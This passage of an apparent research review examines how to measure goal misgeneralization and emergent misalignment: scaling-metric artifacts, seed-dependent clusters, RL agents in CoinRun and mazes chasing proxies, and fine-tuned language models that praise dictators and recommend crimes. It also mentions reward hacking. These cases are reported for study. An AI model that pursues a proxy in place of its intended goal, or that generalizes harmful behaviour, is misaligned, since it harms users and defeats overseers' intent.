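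Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two graded measures, the probability given to the correct option and the Brier score. The correct option's probability also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score improved before that point, but they argue that this was not progress on the task. On a four-option test with evenly spread answers, a model that always gives option A a probability of 1 has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives every option 0.25 gets a much better score, 0.75, though it also ignores the questions. Improvement therefore shows progress on the task only below 0.75, and the models' scores did not fall below that until the loss reached about 2.2.

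They make the same argument about the LaMDA results. They suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each Brier score by the number of options, in which case guessing would score 0.25 with two options, 0.1875 with four and 0.16 with five. If so, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing, and the smaller ones improved smoothly because they became less overconfident, not because they knew more. This is a strong reply on LaMDA, though it rests on a guess about how the scores were calculated. It doesn't apply to the GPT-3 arithmetic results, where the smaller models did score above chance.

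MMLU accuracy is flat over this stretch only to within the precision of the test. At 25 percent accuracy, the margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points either way on MMLU's 14,042 questions and about 2.3 on C-Eval's 1,346, so a rise from 25 to 25.5 percent would be hard to detect at any one point in training. Even so, someone extrapolating from the flat stretch would have wrongly forecast almost no progress.

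Du and colleagues also found a bend in the curve, with performance rising gradually once the loss is low enough. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that abilities are predictable than against the claim that they improve smoothly.

A threshold in loss implies a threshold in model size. If the amount of training data is fixed, they write the loss of a model with N parameters as

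L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove, and N₀ and α are constants. The ability then appears at N = N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α), where η is the threshold loss. Small errors in η matter a great deal. If L∞ were 1.7 and α were 0.25, a threshold of 2.2 would put the onset at 16 times N₀, and a threshold of 2.1 would put it at 39 times N₀. The thresholds also don't transfer directly between laboratories, because loss depends on the training text and on how a model divides text into tokens.

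These models are also old. Berti and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, itself long superseded, solved 96.4 percent of the English school maths problems that the small models had been stuck on.

### Runs that differ only in their seed

Most scaling curves show one training run per model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, changing only the seed, and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that had learned a general method and one that failed on the longer numbers. In a similar counting task with 250 seeds per size, they could pick one seed whose scores jumped as model size increased and another whose scores rose almost in a straight line.

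The choice of summary statistic determines whether the trend looks sudden. In an invented example, successful runs score 90 percent, failed runs score 5 percent, and the chance of success rises from 20 to 40, 60 and 80 percent across four model sizes. The mean score rises steadily, from 22 to 39, 56 and 73 percent, although no single model scores near 39 or 56. The median score is 5 percent at the two smaller sizes and 90 percent at the two larger ones, which looks like a sudden jump. A team that trains one model per size has a 54 percent chance of seeing a single jump with no drops, and a 39 percent chance of seeing at least one drop.

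An average score can hide that each run either succeeds or fails. It can also jump when the chance of success rises quickly, even if the successful runs get no better. In the addition experiment, the most common score jumped at a certain model size, while the mean score and the share of runs above 20 percent accuracy mostly changed gradually, except for a step between two and three layers, where successful runs first appeared. Zhao and colleagues interpret this step as the minimum size for learning the method, and it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

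Under exact match, a long answer is wrong if even one token is wrong, so the researchers built a graded version from the loss on each answer's worst token. The runs still formed two clusters under this score, so pass-fail scoring alone does not explain them.

They found similar clusters in language models. Training many large models from scratch would cost too much, so they used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the last layer with random values and trained each of 80 copies further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10 percent of the mixture, some copies of the smaller model scored near zero and others scored 25 percent or more. All copies of the larger model scored around the level of guessing or better. Across copies, the smaller model's loss on the MMLU answers also had two peaks, which were very unlikely to be due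 to chance (p < 0.001). Its loss on the training text had only one peak, so the split was not visible in the training loss.

Much of this split came from format, since the copies that scored near zero failed to produce a valid option letter. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that MMLU scores generally jump when a model learns the multiple-choice format. That could explain the turning point that Du and colleagues found, but they also found that scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. They suggest that the difference arises because MMLU is harder.

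In their experiment closest to goal misgeneralization, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to turn statements into questions by moving an auxiliary verb to the front, so that "My unicorn does move" becomes "Does my unicorn move?" Every training question fitted both the correct English rule, which moves the main clause's auxiliary, and a simpler rule based on word order, such as moving the first auxiliary. The test used sentences for which the two rules give different results. For "The dog that can bark will run," the correct question starts with "Will", but moving the first auxiliary gives "Can the dog that bark will run?" A model that always follows the correct rule scores 100 percent on this test, and one that always follows the word-order rule scores 0.

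In this report's terms, the correct rule is the intended goal, the word-order rule is the proxy and the test sentences are distinguishing situations. Models with three layers mostly scored around 70 percent and followed neither rule consistently. With six layers, most of the 80 runs scored 100 percent, but some scored 0 because they followed the word-order rule every time. A chart of average accuracy would show the improvement with size but hide the runs that consistently followed the wrong rule. The graded loss also split into separate clusters. These are tiny models following grammar rules, so the experiment shows what can happen with two competing rules but not how often it will happen in large language models.

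There is some evidence that seeds usually matter less than they did in Zhao and colleagues' results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a 2025 study by van der Wal and colleagues, who found that capabilities generally appear at similar stages across training runs, although some runs differ substantially. Zhao and colleagues chose tasks with sudden improvements, so their results probably overstate how often runs split into clusters.

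### Probability given to the wrong answers

In 2023, Schaeffer and his co-authors presented the Brier score as a way to make measured progress smooth. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found that it did little to make that progress predictable. They tested five families of language models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and measured, at each stage of the scoring process, how closely the score on each question tracked the amount of training computation.

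The process starts with the log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write. The next stage turns this into an ordinary probability, and the one after that divides it by the total probability of the listed options:

relative probability of the correct option = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(wrong options)]

The Brier score and accuracy both come from these relative probabilities.

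On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with computation for about 90 percent of questions. With relative probability, 40 percent of questions had a correlation that high. Switching from relative probability to the Brier score made little or no difference, and switching to accuracy lowered the correlations again. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns. The full ordering, from log-probability as the most predictable to accuracy as the least, held in at least 82 percent of comparisons for every type of correlation used.

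Relative scores are less predictable because they depend on the probabilities of specific wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 on a four-option question. The model is right if the other three options get 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them gets the remaining 0.6. Its Brier score is 0.48 in the first case and 0.72 in the second, so even the graded score depends heavily on how the remaining probability is divided. As models grew, the probability of the wrong options tended to rise along with that of the correct one, but the probability of the wrong options still varied by several orders of magnitude for any given probability of the correct one.

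An earlier study had found that the probability of correct options increased smoothly. Du and colleagues point out that the wrong options also became more probable, and that the two separated only near the end of training. The probability a model assigns to the text of a correct answer can therefore rise without the model getting better at choosing that answer over the alternatives.

The log-odds margin between a proxy and an intended action is a relative score. With only two options, it ranks models in the same order as the proxy's relative probability, so switching from relative probabilities to margins cannot restore a lost rank correlation with model size.

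An invented example shows why the margin could be hard to extrapolate. Across four model sizes, the log-probability of the intended action rises linearly from −9 to −8, −7 and −6, and that of the proxy action rises linearly from −10 to −8.8, −7.6 and −6.4. The margin is −1, −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4, so it should reach zero, where the greedy choice flips, after two more sizes. But if the proxy's log-probability really rises by 1.1 nats per size instead of 1.2, the margin will take four more sizes to reach zero. An error of about 8 percent in one slope doubles the number of sizes needed because the margin's slope is a small difference between two much larger slopes.

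The margin could also be easier to predict than either probability alone. If both actions gain or lose probability together on a given prompt, perhaps because the model has learned the answer format, the shared change cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from the other. Which effect is stronger depends on how closely the two probabilities move together. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to move together, but loosely. They measured exam answers, so the worry that a proxy margin is harder to extrapolate than plain loss is reasonable but still needs a direct test.

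### The debate in 2025 and 2026

The largest reanalysis supports gradual change. Berti and colleagues describe work by Sun and Wang (2025), who used results from a public leaderboard to examine 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks showed the sharp transition that Wei and colleagues had described. The curves were continuous but often wavy. Gains became unpredictable beyond about 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and about 84 billion on the harder ones, and performance declined on three of the harder benchmarks.

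This is good evidence that jumps at one universal model size are rare, but weaker evidence against jumps within a single model family. If one family jumps at 3 billion parameters, another at 7 billion and a third at 13 billion, a curve fitted to all of them will rise gradually. The analysis allowed for differences between architectures, but models on a public leaderboard also differ in their training data and later fine-tuning.

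The strongest new evidence for real jumps comes from another 2025 study that Berti and colleagues describe. Gu and colleagues mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large amount of web text and measured how well models learned the facts in them. They found abrupt transitions as models grew and as the share of biographies increased, and the transitions remained when they measured validation loss, a graded score on unseen text. Below a critical share, a model learned almost nothing from the biographies even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity, which training allocates to whatever reduces overall loss most.

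Their result is an exception to the 2023 argument, repeated in *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026), that underlying measures such as token probability improve smoothly and predictably with scale. This is often true, but a change of metric cannot explain a jump in validation loss. An average can also improve smoothly when some of its parts do not.

Others have looked for causes in the test questions and the training data. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted questions by difficulty. On hard questions, performance got worse with scale and then better, while on easy ones it got better, then worse, then better again. The two patterns cancelled out at first, so the overall score stagnated, then rose sharply once performance on the easy questions began to improve again. A graded score averaged over all the questions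 could still hide these patterns.

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) describe a different problem. Developers increasingly use knowledge of common tests when they train models, for instance by including similar tasks. This distorts comparisons between models and claims about emergence, although it isn't cheating, as training on the test questions would be. If a developer's larger models are also newer and have had more of this training, it may explain a jump in scores between sizes.

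Berti and colleagues also discuss an argument by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) that performance curves cannot show whether an ability is emergent. Krakauer and colleagues consider an ability emergent only if the network has developed a simpler internal mechanism that explains the behaviour, however smooth or abrupt the curve is. In a book on deep learning theory, Zhao recommends changing the metric, separating the questions by difficulty, varying the prompts and looking for internal measures that change before the visible jump. Most reported emergent abilities have not been tested this thoroughly. The evidence so far suggests that metrics cause many apparent jumps but not all of them, and there is still no reliable way to tell in advance whether the metric will be the cause of a jump in a new ability.

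### From right answers to proxies

Of these experiments' findings, those about measurement apply most directly to proxy pursuit. Cut-offs, gaps between model sizes, clusters of seeds and mixtures of easy and hard questions can distort a count of proxy choices just as they distort a count of correct answers. Clusters of seeds may matter even more. If half the runs at some size have a margin of 4 nats and half have −4, the average is zero, which looks like indecision even though every run has a strong preference.

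The margin that counts as no preference also has to be chosen carefully. A model that becomes less confident in general will have margins closer to zero, much as the smaller LaMDA models may have improved their Brier scores without learning the task. This change would look like a growing preference for the proxy if the margin started at −4 nats, and a shrinking one if it started at 4 nats.

The direction of change with model size is harder to predict for goal misgeneralization than for capability. A capability test has a right answer, and training usually pushes models towards it, so a forecaster can expect eventual improvement, even when its timing is uncertain. Training may barely distinguish a proxy from the intended goal, so it gives little indication of which one a larger model will follow. Larger models may be better at telling the two apart, or better at exploiting the simpler one.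 Mishra and colleagues found that the shortcut they studied was rare in the larger Qwen models but not in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

Training loss may not help much either. Berti and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Elhady and colleagues in which two models predicted text equally well but behaved very differently on tasks unlike their training data. Goal misgeneralization appears in such unfamiliar situations, so a preference for a proxy may rise, fall or stay the same as models grow, while training loss falls smoothly in all three cases.

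## Reinforcement-learning agents whose goal and proxy can be told apart

In a simple video game, researchers can control exactly how often the intended goal and the proxy require different actions. The best-known experiments use CoinRun, in which the agent starts at the left of each level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels in which the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still ran and jumped competently to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

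### Counting outcomes in CoinRun

The researchers counted an episode as a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck before reaching the coin or the end of the level, and as goal misgeneralization if it missed the coin but reached the end. They measured capability failures in levels like those used for training, but measured goal misgeneralization in the test levels, so the two rates come from different episodes. If moving the coin made an agent die more often, its misgeneralization rate would fall, and the capability-failure rate would not include the extra deaths.

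Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Randomizing it in 2 percent of levels made goal misgeneralization much less common, and larger shares reduced it further.

The raw rate is hard to interpret because an agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes run into it on its way to the right. If this happens in half the levels, the misgeneralization rate cannot exceed 50 percent, even if the agent ignores the coin completely. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would collect an invisible coin. Even the agents that had always seen the coin at the end misgeneralized less often than this baseline implied, which could mean that the coin influenced them somewhat.

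Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own agents and found no such pull toward the coin. The agents' average reward over 1,000 episodes and ten seeds was nearly the same whether the coin was visible or invisible, so they apparently earned it by bumping into the coin by chance. When coins could appear anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, the agents learned to collect coins placed anywhere in a level.

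In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a standard agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and it collected the coin in 59.13 percent of them. That is only 3.63 points more than a script that did nothing but move and jump to the right, which collected the coin in 55.50 percent of levels. The researchers think the agent's advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava. The invisible-coin test isn't affected by such differences in skill, because the same agent plays both versions.

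A baseline can also turn a raw score into a more useful graded measure. For a game about chopping trees, Shah and colleagues define an agent's "affinity" for trees as

affinity = (agent's return − random policy's return) / (greedy policy's return − random policy's return)

where the greedy policy chops trees as fast as it can. Applying the same formula to the coin, with the right-moving script as 0 and a perfect score as 1, gives the standard agent only 0.08. An agent trained with a proprietary method from the company Aligned AI, which collected 71.70 percent of the coins, gets 0.36. Both figures are probably too low, since even an agent that wanted every coin would sometimes die on the way.

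Chance matters less when the agent has to choose between two objects. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials (95 percent Wilson interval, 82 to 94 percent), excluding mazes where the red line was in the way. The training reward was consistent with seeking either lines or yellow things, so whether this counts as goal misgeneralization depends on which the designers wanted.

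The count also doesn't measure how strong the preference was. If the agent was equally likely to choose the gem in every maze, 89 percent would correspond to a margin of 2.1 nats in favour of the gem. But the agent could also have very strongly preferred the gem in most mazes and the line in the rest.

### Different proxies in one agent

The CoinRun agents have an *actor*, which chooses the actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate guides the actor's training and is also a graded measure that researchers can read at any moment. Langosco and colleagues compared it across 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

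They then made the wall at the end permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right, so the true rate of stopping is probably below 2.6 percent. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, so an actor with the same proxy would have stopped there or come back.

The actor had therefore learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall. A researcher who used the critic's estimates to track proxy pursuit would be tracking a preference that the agent doesn't act on. The actor's probabilities predict behaviour better, although the critic's estimates could still influence what the actor learned next if training continued.

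*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* reports such probabilities for one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five region at the top right. The agent was then tested in about 5,000 mazes with a *decision square*, where the route to the cheese separates from the route to the top-right corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them.

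That figure is an average over very different situations. A simple statistical model using three distances between the cheese, the decision square and the corner predicted with 82.4 percent accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that it would. The agent was more drawn to nearby cheese, even when the researchers controlled for the number of steps needed to reach it. A test set with more distant cheese would probably have given a higher rate of proxy pursuit for the same agent.

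The researchers also scored each whole route by the geometric mean of its action probabilities. Unlike the joint probability, this score does not shrink just because a route is longer, so it allows comparisons between long and short routes that a count of completed routes does not.

### A definition with a built-in cut-off

To count episodes that end at the proxy, a researcher must first guess what the proxy is. The formal definition in Langosco and colleagues avoids this by asking which better explains a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions in an episode: an "agent" pursuing some reward function R, or a "device" d reacting to what it observes by a fixed rule. Each explanation is a weighted average over many possibilities:

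p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over reward functions

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over devices

Here τ is the trajectory and η is the prior weight of each reward function or device. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average, p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ).

The researchers checked the definition on scripted routes through a 20-by-20 grid. The possible goals were the accessible squares, and a device could observe only the type of square in front of it. In the misgeneralization case, the route led to the old goal position after the goal had moved. In the capability failure, the policy had memorised one path and moved at random for up to 50 steps until it crossed that path.

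| Type of route | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Advantage of "agent" (nats) | Reported probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 15.1 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 15.9 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | −3 | 0.0674 |
| Correct goal in new positions | 10.5 | 30.5 | 20.0 | 0.9999 |

Smaller numbers in the two likelihood columns mean a better explanation. The misgeneralizing route is far more probable if an agent produced it (14.1 nats, against 30 for a device), while the capability failure fits a device slightly better (69 nats, against 72 for an agent). The last column converts the agent's advantage into a probability with the logistic function. For the capability failure, an advantage of exactly −3 nats would give 0.047, so the reported 0.0674 was presumably calculated from unrounded likelihoods.

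The definition is a pass-fail rule with a cut-off at an average advantage of zero, so a policy at 0.1 nats qualifies and one at −0.1 does not. It also requires "low" reward without setting a number. The reward condition is essential because the misgeneralizing route and the correct one both have a reported probability of 0.9999, so the likelihoods alone do not separate them.

The reported probabilities also hide differences in the likelihoods. The correct route's advantage is 4.1 nats larger than the misgeneralizing route's, so its odds of coming from an agent are about 60 times as high, but both probabilities are so close to 1 that they look the same. A chart of this probability against model size would level off as soon as the models behaved at all purposefully.

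The likelihoods can also compare two goals. Suppose an agent makes the best move for its goal 90 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of four moves at random. A move that serves only the proxy has a probability of 0.925 if the agent is pursuing the proxy and 0.025 if it is pursuing the intended goal. Each such move adds ln(0.925/0.025), or 3.6 nats, in favour of the proxy, and five of them add 18 nats. The total therefore grows with the length of the route, even if the agent's preference stays the same. It measures how sure an observer can be about the goal, not how strongly the agent prefers it, so comparing mazes of different sizes would require dividing the total by the number of moves that distinguish the two goals.

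Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that suitable weights over goals are hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a continuous score for a single known goal, based on how accurately that goal predicts the policy's decisions. A policy that does its best to avoid the goal can score as high as one that pursues it, so a study of proxies would also need to check whether the policy pursues or avoids the proxy.

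### Making distinguishing levels rare

Langosco and colleagues tested no share of random coins between 0 and 2 percent, so their experiment can't show how the change happens in that range. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used three maze games and varied the share of training levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. In one game the cheese is usually in the corner, and in another it is usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse needs keys to open chests, and the proxy is to collect too many keys. After training, they measured the average return in 256 distinguishing levels.

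With standard training, agents misgeneralized until distinguishing levels made up about 10 percent of the training levels in the corner and chest games, and about 1 percent in the dish game. Below these shares, their true return stayed high in ordinary levels, but in distinguishing levels their true return fell while their proxy return was high.

True return and proxy return are graded measures, but in the corner and dish games each episode is nearly pass-fail. Reaching the cheese earns 1 point, which the training discount reduces by only about 0.1 percent per step. Episodes last at most 128 steps, so success is worth at least 0.88 and failure is worth 0. A curve of average returns is therefore nearly a curve of success rates, and the turn at 10 percent is weak evidence of how the agents' preferences changed at smaller shares. A return that rewards speed more heavily can even move in the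 opposite direction from the success rate. In a single-seed reward-hacking experiment in *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, the share of word puzzles solved rose from 0.530 to 0.645 while a score that favoured quick solutions fell from 0.245 to 0.207.

The relation between true and proxy return also depends on the game. In the dish game, an episode ends when the mouse reaches either object, so it can't collect both when they are apart. In the corner game, the mouse can visit the corner and then go on to the cheese, earning full credit on both measures. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found a proxy reward hard to define for the chest game, so they reported the average number of keys the mouse carried. Even a perfect agent can't reach the maximum true return in the corner game, because walls cut off the cheese in about 7 percent of the distinguishing levels. The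 return of agents trained only on distinguishing levels is a more realistic upper limit.

An average return can also mask a mix of successes and failures. The researchers tested the agent from the first of eight seeds for each training setup in one corner-game maze, with the cheese in 122 different positions. As the share of distinguishing levels rose, the agents succeeded in more positions, but some still failed in certain ones. A gradual rise in the average could therefore be another case of varied test items changing from failure to success at different points.

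The share of distinguishing levels at which the trend turns depends on the agent's input and the length of training. The dish appeared in six channels of the input and the cheese in only one, which made the dish easier to learn. When the researchers gave the dish a single channel too, standard training became fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. When training continued past the usual 200 million steps, agents in the dish game gradually stopped misgeneralizing at a share of one in a thousand. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps did not bring them up to the level of most of the alternative methods.

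Those alternatives rely on *regret*, the gap between an agent's return and the best attainable return. An automated adversary looks for levels with high regret and uses them more often in training. An agent that always runs to the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps choosing them. For games in which the agent can see the whole level, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within a small amount of the minimum possible, its return on any mixture of levels is within the same amount of the optimum.

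All the regret-based methods prevented misgeneralization in the corner game when 1 percent of levels distinguished the goal from the proxy, whereas standard training failed. The strongest version, which was given the best attainable return for every level, worked in all three games at every nonzero share of such levels tested. But in the chest game, a version that estimated the best return from experience did worse than standard training.

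### When the graded score itself jumps

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, show that a graded score can change suddenly without any pass-fail rule. They used a version of the corner game with no inner walls, which has only 14,520 combinations of mouse and cheese positions, so they could calculate the agent's regret exactly from its action probabilities.

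In the run described in most detail, the cheese was in the corner in about a third of the training episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. Regret stayed roughly constant for long periods and dropped rapidly between them. On the first plateau, the mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. On the next, it still headed for the top left but passed through the cheese if it could. Finally, it went straight to the cheese. The mouse thus shifted from the proxy to the intended goal in stages, which neither a cut-off nor a shortage of test episodes can explain.

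The result does not show whether log-odds margins also jump. Regret depends on probabilities, so even a margin that changed at a constant rate could produce an S-shaped drop in regret. The result is still the most relevant evidence so far that a graded measure of proxy pursuit may not change smoothly, although it concerns changes during training, not differences between model sizes.

Elliott and colleagues explain the stages with a theory in which learning trades regret against complexity. A simple policy with higher regret can win at first, and a more complex policy with lower regret takes over at about n episodes, where

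n / ln n = (difference in complexity) / (difference in regret)

Running to the corner loses the agent reward only in distinguishing levels, so the difference in regret shrinks in proportion to their share. In an invented example where the difference in complexity is 20 and the difference in regret is 0.1, the change comes after about 1,460 episodes. If distinguishing levels become ten times rarer, the difference in regret falls to 0.01 and the change comes after about 19,800 episodes, nearly 14 times as many. This fits the finding that longer training reduced misgeneralization in the dish game. However, the theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner, and Elliott and colleagues say its exact relation to ordinary training is still unknown.

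### Why these results do not give a trend with model size

These experiments vary the training levels, the agent's input or the training method, but not the size of the network. For example, Langosco and colleagues' 15 maze agents all have 3.5 million parameters and differ only in the size of the area where the cheese could appear during training. Comparing agents of different sizes across studies would not help much, because they also differ in game, training algorithm and baseline. In 2022, Shah and colleagues listed the effect of scale on goal misgeneralization as a subject for future work.

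Network size could still matter because, by the first theorem in Abdel Sadek and colleagues, imperfect training can produce a policy that pursues the proxy when distinguishing levels are rare enough. If larger networks get closer to the optimum with the same amount of training, they might learn the intended goal from a smaller share of distinguishing levels, and the curve would turn at that smaller share. But if no training level is distinguishing, a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly earns full reward whatever the network's size. Any effect of size would then have to come from which of the two goals the network learns more easily.

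## Language models scored by judged answers and by likelihoods

A language model can answer a question in countless ways. Researchers can have a judge model score its answers, or they can choose two answers in advance and measure how probable the model makes each one. They have used both methods to study *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. "Emergent" refers to this unexpected spread, not to a jump with model size. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, credits the discovery to Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code and found that it went on to praise dictators and recommend crimes. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared.

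Emergent misalignment resembles goal misgeneralization in that the training data fit more than one lesson. A model trained on insecure code could learn to write insecure code or to be harmful in general, and researchers can tell which only by asking it about other subjects. But in goal misgeneralization the training signal is correct in every training case, whereas in emergent misalignment researchers deliberately train the model on bad answers. Emergent misalignment also has no proxy that calls for one particular action, since a harmful answer can be deceptive in one case and reckless in another. It is therefore better evidence about how the two kinds of measure behave than about how often models pursue proxies.

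Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, count a case only if fine-tuning caused the change and both the question and the harmful content lie outside the training domain. They also exclude cases in which the model only became less capable, which parallels the distinction between goal misgeneralization and capability failure.

### How each measure works

In the standard judging procedure, researchers sample free-form answers at temperature 1, often to eight open-ended questions that Betley and colleagues selected. A judge model rates the alignment and coherence of each answer from 0 to 100. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is at least 50. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reprints the judge's instructions, which define an alignment score of 0 as "completely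 misaligned with human values".

The coherence cut-off keeps gibberish out of the count, but it can also hide misalignment. Nadaf added a direction associated with a reckless persona to an unmodified model's internal activations, at increasing strengths. The misaligned rate climbed to 45 percent, then fell to 5 percent at the next strength. It fell because only about 5 percent of the model's answers were still coherent, and 87 percent of those were misaligned. Reporting the share of coherent answers next to the rate keeps readers from mistaking such a drop for recovery, just as reporting competence does for agents in a maze.

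Domingues and colleagues average the judge's possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigns it, so a judge split evenly between 20 and 40 produces a 30. This works only if the judge writes each score as a single token. Nadaf's judge wrote numbers digit by digit, so the method would have read a coherence score of 85 as 8. Every answer would then have failed the coherence test, and the misaligned rate would have been zero for every model.

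To calculate a *likelihood margin*, researchers pair each question with one misaligned and one aligned answer and keep both fixed. The model under test writes nothing. It processes each answer token by token, and the researchers add up the log-probabilities that it gives to the tokens:

margin = log p(misaligned answer | question) − log p(aligned answer | question)

The likelihood measure applies the log-odds margin to whole answers instead of single actions. Margins can be very large because a long answer's probability is the product of many probabilities. Across Nadaf's 195 answer pairs, the unmodified model's margins averaged −79 nats and ranged from −328 to 133. A margin of −79 nats means odds of more than 10^34 to 1 in favour of the aligned text, but the model would almost never write either text verbatim.

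Longer answers usually have lower total probabilities. Nadaf dealt with this by choosing pairs whose lengths differed by at most 96 tokens. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, instead divided each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens. Dividing by length can reverse the result. Suppose an aligned answer has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.0, and a misaligned one has 150 tokens with an average of −0.8. The totals are −100 and −120, so the summed margin of −20 nats favours the aligned answer, while the per-token margin of +0.2 favours the misaligned one.

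A method that takes less compute is to list the answers as lettered options and compare the probabilities the model gives each letter as its first token. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways this fails. The model may open with other words and give its letter later, or it may begin with "A" as an article, as in "A better choice would be C".

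Researchers can also compare written answers at the first token where they differ. For "You should see a doctor" and "You should double the dose", those tokens are "see" and "double". The shared opening doesn't affect a summed margin, and ignoring everything after the first difference keeps answer length from affecting the comparison. But "double" might have a high probability because the model is likely to write "You should double-check with a doctor".

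*Propensity models* take yes-or-no outcomes and work back to a graded tendency. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a system with a bias towards red objects that has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. Each question therefore has a range of propensities, from l to u, within which the system will probably succeed:

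P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the system's propensity, σ is the logistic function, a controls how sharply success falls off at the edges of the range, and A scales the peak to 1. GPT-4.1 set l and u for each question using a written scale. The researchers then found the value of θ that made the observed successes and failures most probable.

If the annotating model applies the written scale well, the result has fixed units, unlike a preference recovered from greedy counts. To test the method, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues instructed models to adopt seven levels of each bias, from −3 to +3. The fitted propensity usually correlated with the instructed level at 0.9 or more, although one model's correlation on introversion was only 0.12.

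The method still needs questions near the point where the model's choice changes. When the researchers told OpenAI's o1 to be extremely reluctant to answer beyond its knowledge, the fitted propensity was −13.7 with an error of ±393, which is too large for the estimate to be useful. Adding propensities to a predictor based on capabilities improved its accuracy on unseen benchmarks by only 0.019, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On familiar benchmarks, the improvement was indistinguishable from zero.

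### Insecure code and its educational twin

Nadaf used a single model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and preferred the margin to the judged rate, partly because the judge's scores were coarse. Across 2,100 answers from a fine-tuned model, the judge gave only ten different alignment scores, all multiples of five, and more than four-fifths of the answers scored 20 or 30. Since only scores below 30 count as misaligned, the rate mostly depended on whether the judge gave a 20 or a 30.

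The judged rate was also zero in 400 answers from the unmodified model, so it could not show whether training was starting to push the model in a bad direction. Nadaf could check for this with the margin, because its gradient shows how a tiny change in the model's weights would change it.

Nadaf used this gradient to compare insecure code with the same code in its educational framing. For each version, Nadaf calculated how quickly the first training update to the weights would raise the margin on 75 questions from outside the training data. The insecure version's update would raise it faster on 69 percent of the questions (p ≈ 0.0001). But after full training, the models trained on insecure code had lower rates of answers judged misaligned, at 1.8 to 5.2 percent, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 percent for the models trained on the educational version.

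These results are less contradictory than they look. The gradient describes the first of about 375 training steps, while the judged answers come from the end of training and respond to different questions, the eight standard ones. When Nadaf measured the margin again at the end of training, it had risen by 39.5 nats with the insecure code and 35.0 with the educational version. The order was the same as at the first step, but the gap of 4.5 nats was small compared with the rise they shared.

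The reversed order in the judged rates is weak evidence. A rate of 1.8 percent is about seven answers out of 400. Three of the eight questions produced no misaligned answers from any model, and one question dominated the results.

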